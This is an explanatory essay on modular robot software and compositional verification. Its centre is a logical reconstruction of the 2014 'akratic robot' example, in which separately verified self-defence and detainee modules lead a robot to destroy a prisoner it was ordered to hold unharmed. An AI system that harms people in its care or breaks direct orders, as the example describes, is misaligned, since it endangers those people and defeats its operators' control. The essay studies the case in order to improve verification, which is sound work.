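# Adding ethical and self-defence modules to robots, and verifying the robot that results

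## How robots are built from separately installed modules

Most robots run software that several groups wrote separately. The substrate is the fixed base of this software. It starts the other programs, passes data among them and connects them to the hardware, much as an operating system does on a phone. Modules run on top of the substrate. Each module gives the robot one ability, such as grasping or finding its way through a building, and an owner can install or remove it without rewriting the rest of the software. The substrate and its installed modules, running together, make up the composed robot.

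Verification is the attempt to show, by proof or systematic testing, that a system behaves as its designers require. Verifying each of a robot's modules separately does not guarantee that the whole robot will behave as required. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues published the standard example in 2014. In it, a self-defence module and a prisoner-handling module are each free of problems alone, but a robot with both attacks its prisoner. Understanding the example requires some knowledge of how modules share sensors and motors, and a little logic.

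### Nodes, topics and messages

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a widely used base for robot software. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) built the verification method in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* around it because so much of the research literature uses it. ROS's *Basic Concepts* describes the current generation, ROS 2, as middleware, a layer that carries messages between programs. Despite its name, ROS is not a full operating system.

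Those programs are called nodes. ROS's *Nodes* recommends that each node do one logical thing, and ROS's *Understanding nodes* gives the examples of controlling the wheel motors and publishing the readings of a laser range-finder. A module may consist of one node or a dozen. According to the older ROS wiki, one benefit of this design is that a crash stays confined to the node where it happens. This does not prevent a node that is still running from sending a harmful command.

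Nodes communicate mostly through topics, which are named channels. A message is one packet of data sent over a topic. Nodes that send data to a topic are its publishers, and nodes that receive data from it are its subscribers. A topic can have any number of each, and every subscriber receives every message. ROS's *Topics* calls this arrangement "anonymous", meaning that a subscriber's code ordinarily takes no account of which publisher sent a message, although it can look this up. Developers can therefore swap one publisher for another without changing the rest of the system, which is a large part of what makes a module installable.

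ROS checks the form of messages but has no automatic check on their meaning. If a field should hold a whole number, only a whole number gets through. The standard message for a motion sensor, for instance, gives the rate of rotation in radians per second, a unit developers keep to by convention. If a new module published degrees per second in the same field, the message would pass every check, and the rest of the robot would overestimate its rate of rotation by a factor of about 57.

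### From camera to wheels

TU Delft's *ROS core concepts* uses a robot that chases a ball as its running example. Such a robot can be built from four nodes. A camera node publishes images. A detection node subscribes to the images, finds the ball in them and publishes its position. A steering node subscribes to the position and publishes a velocity command, say 0.4 metres per second forward and 0.5 radians per second to the left. ROS has a standard message type for such commands, called Twist. A motor node subscribes to the velocity commands and calculates how fast each wheel must turn. If the wheels are 0.3 metres apart, the right one has to run at 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.475 metres per second and the left one at 0.325, which makes the robot curve left towards the ball.

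Suppose the owner now installs a second module, which keeps the robot away from staircases. This module also moves the robot by publishing velocity commands. If both modules publish on the topic the motor node subscribes to, the motor node receives the two streams interleaved and carries out whichever message came last. Near a staircase with a ball at the bottom, the robot would jerk forwards and backwards many times a second, even though each module was working as its developer intended.

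### Several modules, one set of motors

A robot needs a rule for choosing which module moves it at a given moment. Engineers call this choice arbitration, and the common solution in ROS is a multiplexer, a node that receives the competing commands on separate topics and passes on one of them.

The ROS package twist_mux uses fixed priorities to choose which input controls the robot. Whoever assembles the robot gives each input a number from 0 to 255, and the active input with the highest number takes control. In the package's example configuration, autonomous navigation has priority 10, a keyboard 90, and a joystick and a tablet 100 each, although the documentation advises against giving two inputs the same number. Each input also has a timeout, half a second in the example, so if the joystick stops sending, control passes to the next input that is still active. An integrator can also add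 locks. A lock is a yes-or-no topic with its own priority, and while it is on, it blocks the inputs that rank below it. For example, a "pause" lock at 100 blocks the navigation and the keyboard but leaves the joystick in command. twist_mux selects a command by priorities, timeouts and locks, regardless of the command's content, and the selected command reaches the motors unchanged. A similar ROS package, *yocs_cmd_vel_mux*, also lets only one topic at a time command the robot.

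An alternative is to let the modules vote. In the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, which Julio Rosenblatt developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, each module scores every possible steering direction, and the robot takes the direction with the highest weighted sum. Suppose one module scores hard left at 1, straight ahead at 0.6 and hard right at −1, while another scores them at −1, 0.6 and 1. With equal weights, hard left and hard right each sum to 0 and straight ahead sums to 1.2, so the robot drives straight ahead, although neither module ranked that first. This may be a sensible compromise, but testing either module alone would not have revealed it.

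A designer can also have a single arbiter make all the decisions and issue all the commands, while the other modules supply only information and proposals. Unlike a table of priorities, the arbiter can compare proposals by their content and likely consequences. But most of the difficulty then lies in the arbiter, which may need changes before the robot can make proper use of a newly installed module.

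The choice of scheme affects how far a proof about one module applies to the whole robot. A developer might prove that a navigation module never commands the robot to within half a metre of a person. If that module is installed in twist_mux at priority 10, the proof covers the robot's movements only while no input with a higher priority number is active.

### Modules that add and modules that restrain

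Modules for self-defence, prisoner handling and grasping add to what the robot can do. Other modules, such as a speed limiter or an ethical layer, restrain it. An ethical layer judges the robot's possible actions by ethical rules and blocks or replaces some of them. An ability module only has to publish commands, but a restraining module must sit between the commands and the motors, or hold a lock over them. Commands that reach the motors by any other path bypass the restraint, however good its rules are.

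Makers have commercial reasons to want both kinds of module to be separable. A company that builds good robot hands may lack expertise in the rules for guarding prisoners and would rather buy that module from an expert. A hospital and a warehouse can use the same grasping module under different restrictions. When a regulation changes, replacing one restraining module costs much less than retraining and retesting everything else.

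Safety is another argument for modules. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss robots that run on foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on broad data. They argue that training such a model to behave well improves its typical behaviour, but that when the training fails, nothing stops a bad decision from reaching the motors. They conclude that the protection should be outside the model. They also think it should consist of several specialised parts, because a filter that enforces physical limits cannot infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous in the circumstances, and a program that reasons about circumstances is too slow to prevent a collision. Their design has a monitoring layer that estimates risk and an intervention layer with two gates. One gate screens plans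 and makes the robot replan if it rejects them, and the other filters motor commands.

Kim and colleagues say one advantage of keeping guardrails outside the model is that engineers can verify and update each one independently. The case for keeping them outside seems strong, but independent verification is less clearly an advantage, since both modules in the prisoner example had passed that kind of check.

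Standards bodies have begun to specify what should come with a module. ISO 22166-1 (International Organization for Standardization, 2021) covers modules for service robots, which do useful work for people outside industrial automation. It requires openly specified interfaces and properties, so that an integrator can combine modules from different makers. It also gives guidance on applying existing safety and security standards to modules, though it is not itself a safety standard. ISO 22166-201 (2024) adds a common information model, in effect a uniform data sheet, which helps an integrator connect a module correctly. Checking by logic whether two modules are compatible requires a fuller description, which can be called the module's declaration. It states what the module treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and what information it has.

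### Learned models and downloadable skills

Kim and colleagues distinguish three uses of foundation models in the chain from camera to wheels. A model used as a perception module turns images into descriptions of objects, including objects that were not in its training data for the task. A language model used as a planning module maps an instruction such as "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen" onto a sequence of ready-made skills, like moving to a place or grabbing an object. A vision-language-action model used as an action module converts images and instructions directly into the robot's movements. OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model of this type, was trained on a large collection of robot demonstrations. This last use removes most of the intermediate topics of the ball-chasing robot. A verifier can no longer read the ball's estimated position between detection and steering, because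 no separate message contains it.

OM1, a modular software base for robots from the company OpenMind, keeps the intermediate messages and writes many of them in English. According to OpenMind's *Architecture*, one model captions the camera images, another transcribes speech, and a third component merges the results into a paragraph about the robot's surroundings. Language models then choose what to do. A small one reacts in about 300 milliseconds, a larger one deliberates for about two seconds, and a third writes a critique of the robot's interactions with people every 30 seconds. A hardware layer then converts a decision, such as picking up an apple, into commands for the arm, often through ROS 2. According to OpenMind's *OM1*, developers can create new behaviours by editing the language model's instructions in a configuration file, so a module for such a robot may contain little more than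 text.

The restraints are text as well. According to the OpenMind documentation, each configuration has a required field for the laws the robot must follow. OpenMind's *Asimov governance* describes an experimental feature that takes the rules from a public blockchain, where anyone can inspect them, and inserts them into the prompts of the language models that choose the actions. The current rules are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, with additions such as a minimum distance of 50 centimetres from humans unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise. The makers can update these rules separately from the skills, but their effect depends on the language model complying, and the function that fetches them returns nothing if the request to the blockchain fails. OpenMind does not rely on these rules alone. Its *Configuration* directs developers to handle collision avoidance in fast low-level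 control loops that run alongside the language models.

Owners can also download skills made by others. In early 2026, OpenMind launched an app store for humanoid and four-legged robots from ten manufacturers, with five applications, all its own, Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported. OpenMind's founder, Jan Liphardt, expects thousands of applications, for work from nursing to home safety. EHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* (2025) reports that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree announced a store for its humanoids on December 13, 2025, and that its competitor AgiBot had introduced a similar platform two months earlier. Unitree's users can upload motions they have trained and install other people's with one click. The public beta had three actions, according to Yicai Global's *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing of World's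 First Humanoid Robot*. By the official opening in May 2026, the actions included dancing and boxing. The store works with one model, the G1, and requires a minimum system version, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* (2026).

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, formally launched an app store for its small Reachy Mini robot that same month with about 200 apps, including an office receptionist and baby monitors, according to Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store* (2026). Hugging Face's *Building & Publishing Apps* confirms that any owner can publish an app and any other owner can install it in one click. The apps are mostly harmless entertainment and household aids, very different from prisoner handling, but the practical situation behind the 2014 example now exists. People who have never met write modules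 for the same robot, and the owner may be the first person to run a particular combination. A minimum system version can be used to check whether a module is compatible with the substrate, but not how it will behave alongside the other modules.

### Stating and proving what a robot will do

Verifying a robot requires a specification, which is a precise statement of required behaviour, such as "the gripper never presses with more than 20 newtons". A trace records one possible run as a sequence of states or messages, such as "gripper open, gripper closing at 5 newtons, gripper closed at 12 newtons". A robot meets its specification if every trace it could produce meets that specification.

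The two basic types of specification are safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, as with the 20-newton limit. A finite part of a trace is enough to show a violation, in this case a single reading of 21 newtons. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the robot returning to its charger. No finite part of a trace can show that this property is violated, because the robot might still return later.

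The distinction can turn on a small detail. Sayom and Garcia (2025), in *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, study a drone that must release its parachute when its battery runs low in the air. They write the requirement as

$$G(\text{battery\_low} \wedge \text{airborne} \rightarrow F_{[0,\Delta]}\ \text{deployed})$$

where $G$ means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and $F_{[0,\Delta]}$ means "at some moment within the next $\Delta$ seconds". This is a safety property. If $\Delta$ is two seconds, a recording of two seconds with a low battery, a flying drone and no parachute refutes it. Delete the deadline, so that the parachute need only open eventually, and it becomes a liveness property, which a runtime monitor (a program that watches the running system and reports violations) could never catch the drone breaking.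 The software in their example does break the requirement, through a flaw modelled on one in real drone firmware: a check on altitude prevents deployment if the drone is too low or too high. A limit on altitude is a reasonable precaution for an ordinary release, and it defeats the emergency one.

Two methods can establish that a property holds in every trace. In model checking, a computer searches every state a system can reach. For a robot on a small grid, this means trying every position and every obstacle layout. Theorem proving derives the property by mathematical argument, for example by proving that a route planner never returns a path through an obstacle, whatever the size of the map. Luckcuck and colleagues describe earlier work on an inspection rover that needed both methods. Model checking of the planner could not handle grids larger than 4 × 4. A proof then covered grids of any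 size, but it used a simplified version of the planner, which may have made it less accurate.

Neither proof nor testing suits every module. In *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proved properties of a rover's planner and decision-making agent, but assigned the obstacle-detection component to testing and simulation because it might contain a learned part that formal methods could not verify. They also warn against automatically ranking proof above testing, because a proof usually concerns an abstract model, while a test runs the code that will control the robot. They combine these different kinds of results into a statement about the whole robot using contracts, which specify what each module assumes and guarantees.

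Reasoning about what a robot ought to do requires a more explicit description. A knowledge base is a set of logical statements that describes the information a module or the substrate holds and what it does. A logical derivation is a chain of steps, each following a fixed rule, that leads from those statements to a conclusion. For example, a perception module's knowledge base might contain "object 7 is a glass" and "glasses are fragile", and a grasping module's might contain "grip fragile objects with less than 5 newtons". Together, they let one derive that the robot should grip object 7 with less than 5 newtons, which cannot be derived from either knowledge base alone. This conclusion is wanted, but the same rules can also produce unwanted ones.

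Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has a symbol for the "should" in that example. If $p$ stands for "the robot stops", then $O\,p$ means that it is obligatory that the robot stops. The other categories are defined in terms of obligation. An action is forbidden if it is obligatory not to do it, $O\,\neg p$, where $\neg$ means "not". It is optional if neither doing it nor leaving it undone is obligatory, $\neg O\,p \wedge \neg O\,\neg p$. $O\,p$ does not imply $p$, because a robot can fail to do what it ought to do. In standard deontic logic, however, $O\,p$ and $O\,\neg p$ contradict each other. Classical logic allows any statement to be derived from a contradiction, so a set of statements that entails both would also entail that any action is permitted.

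Conflicts between modules are hard to spot because most of a robot's obligations are conditional. For example, a security module might have the rule "if the burglar alarm sounds, it is obligatory to lock the door", and a fire module the rule "if there is a fire, it is obligatory not to lock the door". The two rules are consistent with each other, and a contradiction appears only when the facts include both an alarm and a fire. The developer of either module might never have had reason to test that situation.

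## A self-defence module that becomes dangerous beside a second module

The burglar-alarm rule and the fire rule clash because they impose opposite obligations. In the prisoner example, only the prisoner-handling module imposes an obligation, and the self-defence module gives the robot a motive to break it. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014) published the example in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, a paper for an engineering-ethics conference in Chicago. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) reprinted the paper's definition and story in the slides for a lecture, *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*.

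The word "akratic" comes from akrasia, Greek for weakness of will. An akratic person believes they ought to do one thing but does another. The 2014 abstract gives the example of Jones, who knows he ought not to drink to the point of passing out but does so when he is with his friends. Bringsjord and his co-authors think that only persons can suffer from the full condition, because it requires felt experience, and that robots cannot be persons. But they think a robot could have a purely "intellectual" version, with the same pattern of belief, desire and action, without the feeling. Their definition refers only to this pattern, so using it doesn't require sharing their view of consciousness.

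### Robert and the sparkbots

Robert is a Nao, a humanoid robot made by Aldebaran. In the story it starts out as a rescue robot in the field, and its makers install a self-defence module, *selfd*. Later its handlers give it the new task of taking and managing detainees, and install a second module, *deta*, for this. Bringsjord and colleagues call *selfd* "free of any issues" by itself. The handlers install *deta* "cheerfully", because someone had "shown" (inverted commas in the original) that it was free of problems.

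The detainees are also robots, from an enemy class called sparkbots, which have knocked Robert over in the past and seriously injured it. The authors chose revenge because it is a temptation that human soldiers know. They also wanted Robert to be able to take revenge only by breaking a direct order, so that the act would clearly be forbidden. Robert's order is to detain and hold any sparkbot it finds. The obligatory action is therefore to keep holding the sparkbot unharmed, and the forbidden action is to harm it in revenge.

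In the first of two demonstration sequences, Robert meets a sparkbot, immobilises it and holds it. Robert then develops a desire for revenge, rated on an imagined intensity scale from 1 (slight) to 5 (irresistible). It proves to itself that it ought not to destroy its prisoner, but destroys it anyway. The second sequence repeats the situation with Robert controlled by a layered system for ethical reasoning, connected at the level of the robot's operating system, and the prisoner survives. Shortly before the conference, RPI's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) announced the pair as two autonomous robots, one that succumbs to the temptation and one that resists it.

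According to the RAIR Lab, the group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute that built the demonstration, the resisting robot must be able to recognise an instance of akrasia and to reason about actions it has not taken, as in "if I had hurt this prisoner, I would have been committing an akratic action". The second ability is hard to supply with elementary logic, in which an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. For a robot that has hurt nobody, "if I hurt the prisoner, I act wrongly" and "if I hurt the prisoner, I do nothing wrong" would both be true, so neither would help it decide.

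### The definition of an akratic robot

In the formal model, $rs$ is the substrate and $m_1, \dots, m_n$ are the modules, each with its own knowledge base. To find out about the composed robot, a verifier pools all the statements and asks what follows from them. The robot is akratic if eight conditions, $D_1$ to $D_8$, follow:

$$KB_{rs} \cup KB_{m_1} \cup \dots \cup KB_{m_n} \vdash D_1, \dots, D_8$$

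The sign $\cup$ joins the sets of statements, and $\vdash$ means that a logical derivation leads from the left side to the right.

The statements are in a language called the deontic cognitive event calculus. Its base is the event calculus, a logic for describing which events happen and what holds at which time. On top of this it has operators for an agent's states, among them $B$ for belief, $K$ for knowledge, $D$ for desire, $I$ for intention, $P$ for perception and $O$ for obligation. Slightly simplified, with $r$ for the robot, the first condition reads

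$$B(r, \text{now}, O(r, t_o, \Phi, \text{happens}(\text{action}(r, \alpha_o), t_o)))$$

The robot believes now that, in situation $\Phi$, it ought to perform the action $\alpha_o$ at time $t_o$. The obligation takes both the situation and the action as arguments, unlike $O\,p$ in standard deontic logic, which takes only one. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019), which uses the same calculus, explains this choice by noting that the one-place "ought" is known to lead to contradictions.

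The conditions are easier to compare if we leave out the agent, the situation and most of the times. Here $h$ stands for "Robert keeps holding the sparkbot unharmed" and $a$ stands for "Robert attacks the sparkbot".

| | Condition | In short symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot believes it ought to do the obligatory action | $B(O\,h)$ |
| 2 | It desires to do the forbidden action | $D\,a$ |
| 3 | Doing the forbidden action rules out doing the obligatory one | $a \rightarrow \neg h$ |
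| 4 | It knows this | $K(a \rightarrow \neg h)$ |
| 5 | When it acts, the desire overrides the belief | $I\,a \wedge \neg I\,h$ |
| 6 | It does the forbidden action | $a$ |
| 7 | It does so because of the desire | $\Gamma \cup \{D\,a\} \vdash a$, but $\Gamma \setminus \{D\,a\} \nvdash a$ |
| 8 | Later it believes it ought to have done the obligatory action instead | $B_{\text{later}}(O\,h)$ |

Condition 5 requires only that the robot intends the attack and does not intend to keep holding its prisoner; it includes no inner struggle. The paper calls this condition "humbling" and admits that overriding, as it defines the term, is purely mechanical and lacks the surge of emotion a person feels at such a moment.

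Condition 7 is a pair of tests on derivations, not a statement in the calculus. The attack must follow from the premises $\Gamma$ when they include the desire, and must not follow when the desire is removed. This is a reasonable way to express "because", but the definition of akrasia leaves out a good deal of behaviour that is just as dangerous to the prisoner. If a robot has two independent and sufficient reasons to attack, the attack still follows without the desire, so the robot is not akratic. A robot that never comes to believe it did wrong is not akratic either.

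Bringsjord and Giancola also reprint the claim that a verifier can describe a module by a knowledge base and reason rigorously about its properties without knowing what it is built from. The module could be a neural network that uses no logic internally. The claim rests on a theorem that proof in first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some", can simulate any computation. The theorem establishes that every program has a logical description, but not that anyone can write a useful one. The description that can be read directly off a neural network is a list of its weights and additions, without words such as "prisoner" and "threat". Someone has to supply a statement like "this module treats sparkbots as threats", and that statement may be wrong.

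### A reconstruction, line by line

A few statements of propositional logic are enough to show how the two modules interact. The formulas below are reconstructed from the story, not taken from the paper. They omit times and beliefs and treat $D\,a$ and $O\,h$ as units. Of the two new letters, $s$ stands for "there is a sparkbot in front of Robert" and $c$ for "the sparkbot is in custody".

| Line | Statement | Meaning | Origin |
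|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $D\,a \rightarrow a$ | If Robert desires to attack, it attacks | substrate |
| 2 | $a \rightarrow \neg h$ | Attacking rules out holding the sparkbot unharmed | substrate |
| 3 | $s \rightarrow D\,a$ | A sparkbot triggers the desire to attack | *selfd* |
| 4 | $s \rightarrow c$ | Robert takes any sparkbot it meets into custody | *deta* |
| 5 | $c \rightarrow O\,h$ | Robert ought to hold a sparkbot in custody unharmed | *deta* |
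| 6 | $s$ | There is a sparkbot | situation |
| 7 | $D\,a$ | Robert desires to attack | 3, 6 |
| 8 | $a$ | Robert attacks | 1, 7 |
| 9 | $\neg h$ | Robert does not hold the sparkbot unharmed | 2, 8 |
| 10 | $c$ | The sparkbot is in custody | 4, 6 |
| 11 | $O\,h$ | Robert ought to hold it unharmed | 5, 10 |
| 12 | $O\,h \wedge \neg h$ | Robert ought to hold it unharmed and does not | 9, 11 |

Lines 7 to 9 need only the self-defence module, and lines 10 and 11 need only the detainee module. Line 12 is the first that needs both.

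Neither module could have produced line 12 without the other. To show that a statement does not follow from a set of premises, we can describe a situation in which the premises are all true and the statement is false. Without the detainee module, suppose that Robert meets a sparkbot, desires to attack it and does so, with no custody and no duty to hold anything. Lines 1, 2, 3 and 6 are then true and $O\,h$ is false, so no duty is broken. Without the self-defence module, suppose that Robert takes the sparkbot into custody, ought to hold it unharmed, does so and has no desire to attack. Lines 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 are then true and $\neg h$ is false. So neither developer could have derived, from the substrate and their own module, that Robert breaks its duty to a prisoner. This does not prove that Robert never would, because lines 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 establish what Robert ought to do but do not guarantee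 that it does it.

The twelve lines do not contradict each other, because a robot can have a duty and fail to carry it out. A program that searched the pooled knowledge bases for contradictions would catch the door that must be both locked and unlocked, but it would miss the problem with Robert unless it also searched for broken obligations.

### Where the fault lies

The table omits a detail from the story's first sequence, in which past injuries have given Robert a lasting desire to destroy any sparkbot it can. If that desire is a separate assumption, then $D\,a$ belongs among the premises, line 3 is unnecessary, and line 12 follows from the substrate, the desire and the detainee module. In that case, the self-defence module plays no part in the attack, and the example does not show that such a module becomes dangerous beside a second one.

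Bringsjord and colleagues avoid this in the formal half of the paper, where they suppose that nobody wanted or built in any akratic behaviour, and that it could arise as an unintended consequence of poor engineering. Robert's behaviour is only "seemingly vengeful", because his self-defence rule looks like a grudge from outside. This reading is better, and the reconstruction follows it, but it fits awkwardly with condition 7. The reconstruction derives the desire, $D\,a$, at line 7 from a rule and a fact, so $D\,a$ is not a premise that one could delete. To test whether the attack happens because of the desire, one has to delete the rule in line 3 that generates it.

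That rule has an obvious defect: it never lets a threat end. Suppose the developer had written

$$s \wedge \neg c \rightarrow D\,a$$

so that only a sparkbot at large triggers the desire. Line 7 no longer follows, and the prisoner is safe from the self-defence module. It is tempting to conclude that the module was faulty from the start and that the combination merely exposed it. There is something to this. A reviewer who asked what the rescue robot would do to a sparkbot lying on its back with a flat battery would have found the same defect without any prisoners, since the original rule has Robert attack that one too.

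Still, $\neg c$ is true in every situation met by a rescue robot that takes no prisoners. The two versions of the rule therefore behave identically, and no test within the robot's actual job could have distinguished them. The first developer had no reason to represent custody, which becomes relevant only with the second module. "Free of any issues" was probably a fair verdict relative to the specification of a rescue robot. Installing the detainee module changed that specification, and nobody checked whether the verdict still applied.

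Line 1 is also a candidate for repair, because it turns desire into action without any check. If the substrate had first checked the robot's obligations, the robot would have spared the prisoner regardless of the self-defence rule. The paper favours making the repair here, at the level of the operating system. In a robot built on ROS, line 1 would correspond to the arbitration rule, and a multiplexer that ranked the detainee module above the self-defence module might have kept the arm still.

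Changing either line 1 or line 3 would therefore prevent the bad conclusion. We can use logic to identify the premises that lead to it, but who should have written their premise differently depends on who could have known about the others.

### Whether the calculus leaves room for akrasia

Condition 5 is hard to reconcile with one of the calculus's own rules of inference. Bringsjord and Giancola reprint the rules with their numbers, and rule R14, with agent and times left out, is

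$$\frac{B(\Phi) \qquad B(O(\Phi, h)) \qquad O(\Phi, h)}{K(I\,h)}$$

By R14, if the robot believes that it is in situation $\Phi$, believes that it ought to do $h$ in that situation, and really ought to, then it knows that it intends to do $h$. Let $\Phi$ be "the sparkbot is in custody" and $h$ be holding the sparkbot unharmed. At the moment of the attack, Robert believes that the sparkbot is in custody and that it ought to hold the sparkbot unharmed, and it does have this duty. Robert therefore knows that it intends to do so.

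*Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017), another paper that uses the calculus, describes two of its rules: an agent knows whatever it perceives, and whatever it knows is true. So Robert does intend to hold the sparkbot unharmed. By rule R13, an agent that intends to act perceives itself acting. Robert therefore perceives, and hence knows, that it is holding the sparkbot unharmed, so it is in fact doing so. These conclusions contradict condition 5, which requires that Robert lack this intention, and conditions 3 and 6, which together require that it not hold the sparkbot unharmed.

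The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* attributes to R. M. Hare the view that nobody who genuinely and fully believes they ought to do one thing can do another instead. R14 comes close to making this a law governing the robot's mind, but adds the condition that the obligation must be real.

There are ways to avoid the contradiction, but each has a drawback. Condition 1 requires only that the robot believes in its obligation. If the pooled knowledge bases contain that belief but not the obligation itself, R14 lacks its third premise and does not apply. The logic then no longer includes Robert's duty to its prisoner, only its belief that it had one. Alternatively, Robert might not believe that the sparkbot is in custody, but then the attack would be a mistake about the facts rather than weakness of will.

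Timing offers another way out. The formal version of condition 1 dates the belief to the moment of reasoning, which may come before the attack. If the belief lapses in between, R14 does not apply when Robert strikes. In *Two Varieties of Akrasia* (2024), Daniel Thero, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, calls this kind of case "Greek" akrasia, in which desire clouds or shuts off the belief at the moment of action. In "Augustinian" akrasia, the belief stays clear and the will fails. Thero's example is Augustine's account of stealing pears as a youth, knowing full well that it was wrong and enjoying it for that reason. The 2014 paper explicitly sets out to define the Augustinian kind, but when R14 is in force and the obligation is real, the calculus allows only the Greek kind.

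Thero also changed the disputed condition. The 2014 version had a desire overriding a belief. In his new definition, which concerns human agents, the desire to do the faulty action overrides the desire to do the obligatory one. This fits the robot in the 2014 abstract, which "desires to refrain" from firing on prisoners but fires anyway, better than it fits Robert, whose only desire in the story is to destroy. The change does not remove the difficulty with R14, which derives the intention from the obligation regardless of desires. Thero also drops condition 8's requirement of later regret, because he wants to analyse what goes wrong up to the moment of action.

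The contradiction weakens the claim that Robert is akratic more than it weakens the lesson about modules. Line 12 of the reconstruction uses neither intentions nor beliefs. R14 would change how the problem shows up. Here it amounts to adding the premise $O\,h \rightarrow h$, which says that Robert does what it ought to do. Line 11 then yields $h$, line 9 yields $\neg h$, and the pooled knowledge bases are inconsistent. A search for contradictions would now find the conflict. But since anything follows from a contradiction, the knowledge bases would prove both that Robert attacks its prisoner and that it does not, so a verifier could not use them to predict which.

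A logic with exceptions would handle the clash more gracefully. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in defeasible deontic logic, which has strict rules, whose conclusions always follow, and defeasible rules, whose conclusions fail if a conflicting rule of higher priority applies. In that system one could write

$$r_1: s \Rightarrow_P a \qquad\quad r_2: c \Rightarrow_O \neg a \qquad\quad r_2 > r_1$$

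A sparkbot makes an attack permissible, custody makes it obligatory not to attack, and the second rule overrides the first. Installing the detainee module would then withdraw a permission that Robert had before. The classical logic of the reconstruction cannot do this, because adding a knowledge base never removes old conclusions. If the attack follows from the substrate and *selfd*, it still follows when *deta* is added, whatever *deta* contains. Withdrawing the permission requires the ranking $r_2 > r_1$, which compares rules from two modules, so somebody who has read both modules has to write it.

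### What the demonstrations prove

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, distinguish two ways to establish that a robot deserves trust. One can run it on test cases or prove that it will behave as expected. They object to relying on test cases because a robot may pass every test and still not behave as expected later. By that standard, the second sequence, in which Robert resists, is weak evidence that the ethical layer works, because it shows success in only one situation, which the layer's designers chose themselves.

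The first sequence needs less evidence, because a single case is enough to show that something can happen. Even so, the same laboratory devised the modules, the enemy and the grudge, and the authors assume that a sparkbot could topple a Nao. The sequence shows that people who set out to build a robot that destroys its prisoner against its own reasoning can do so, and can connect the reasoning to a physical machine. The derivation is more general, because it applies to any robot whose modules fit the descriptions, however staged the performance was, but not to other robots.

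Neither the story nor the derivation shows how often modules from independent developers interact badly, but roboticists had met the problem outside staged examples. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Fourth International Cognitive Robotics* discusses robots whose programs consist of many behaviours running at once, each pursuing a simple, well-defined goal. It reports that combining these behaviours often causes global interactions that nobody can debug by examining the behaviours individually.

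## When a property proved of one module holds for the whole robot

Some properties of a single module hold in every robot that includes it. For example, if a gripper module lowers every force command above 20 newtons to that limit just before publishing it, whatever messages it receives, then no other module can make it publish a command of 21 newtons. Other properties, proved just as carefully, fail as soon as a second module starts running. Whether a property holds for the whole robot depends on the kind of property and on what its proof assumed about everything outside the module.

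### Why safety properties carry over

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, make the idea of a safety property exact. They treat a property as a set of infinite runs, and if a program stops, they repeat its last state forever. A property $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any continuation. In words, every run that breaks $P$ has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.

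If a developer proves that a module satisfies a safety property $P$ in every environment, meaning whatever the other programs, people and objects around it do, then the composed robot also satisfies $P$. Suppose some run of the robot broke $P$. Because $P$ is a safety property, that run would have a finite beginning after which no continuation could satisfy $P$. The module could produce the same beginning in an environment that behaved exactly as the other modules did. Every continuation there would also break $P$, which contradicts the proof.

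In this case, installing more modules only removes possibilities. The developer's analysis allows any message to reach the gripper module, but in the robot that module receives only what the other modules send. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) expresses this with sets. A module's specification is the set of all histories of the world in which that module works correctly. Two modules with specifications $S_1$ and $S_2$ both work correctly in the histories that belong to both sets, so the specification of the pair is $S_1 \cap S_2$. If $S_1$ lies inside $P$, the set of histories that have a given property, then so does $S_1 \cap S_2$.

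The intersection is correct only if the two specifications use the same names for the same things and each allows the other module to change its own outputs. The modules must also be distinct. If a robot with two arms runs two copies of the gripper module, intersecting the module's set with itself gives the same set, which describes one gripper. To describe two grippers, the integrator has to give the second copy its own name and topics.

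### Another module changes the environment

*Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) points out that no system behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. Most specifications therefore have the form "if the environment satisfies $E$, the module guarantees $M$". The module cannot enforce the assumption $E$. In the paper's example, a program can assume that nobody presses two keys on a keyboard at once, but it cannot control the user's fingers.

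Suppose a navigation module keeps the robot's centre at least 0.8 metres from any person. The robot's body has a radius of 0.3 metres, so this leaves at least half a metre of clear space. The owner then installs a fetching module, which picks up a plank 1.8 metres long and holds it crosswise. The plank extends 0.9 metres to either side of the centre, so it can hit a person even when the navigation module keeps the required distance. This can happen even if the two modules never exchange a message, because the fetching module changes the robot's shape and the 0.8-metre limit assumed a radius of 0.3 metres.

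The assumption can also concern data. In the inspection rover that Cardoso and colleagues specify, the planner guarantees obstacle-free routes on the assumption that the detection component has supplied a correct set of obstacles. If a new module tidied the map by deleting anything that moves, the planner would still reason correctly and avoid every obstacle on its list, but the rover might drive into a pedestrian.

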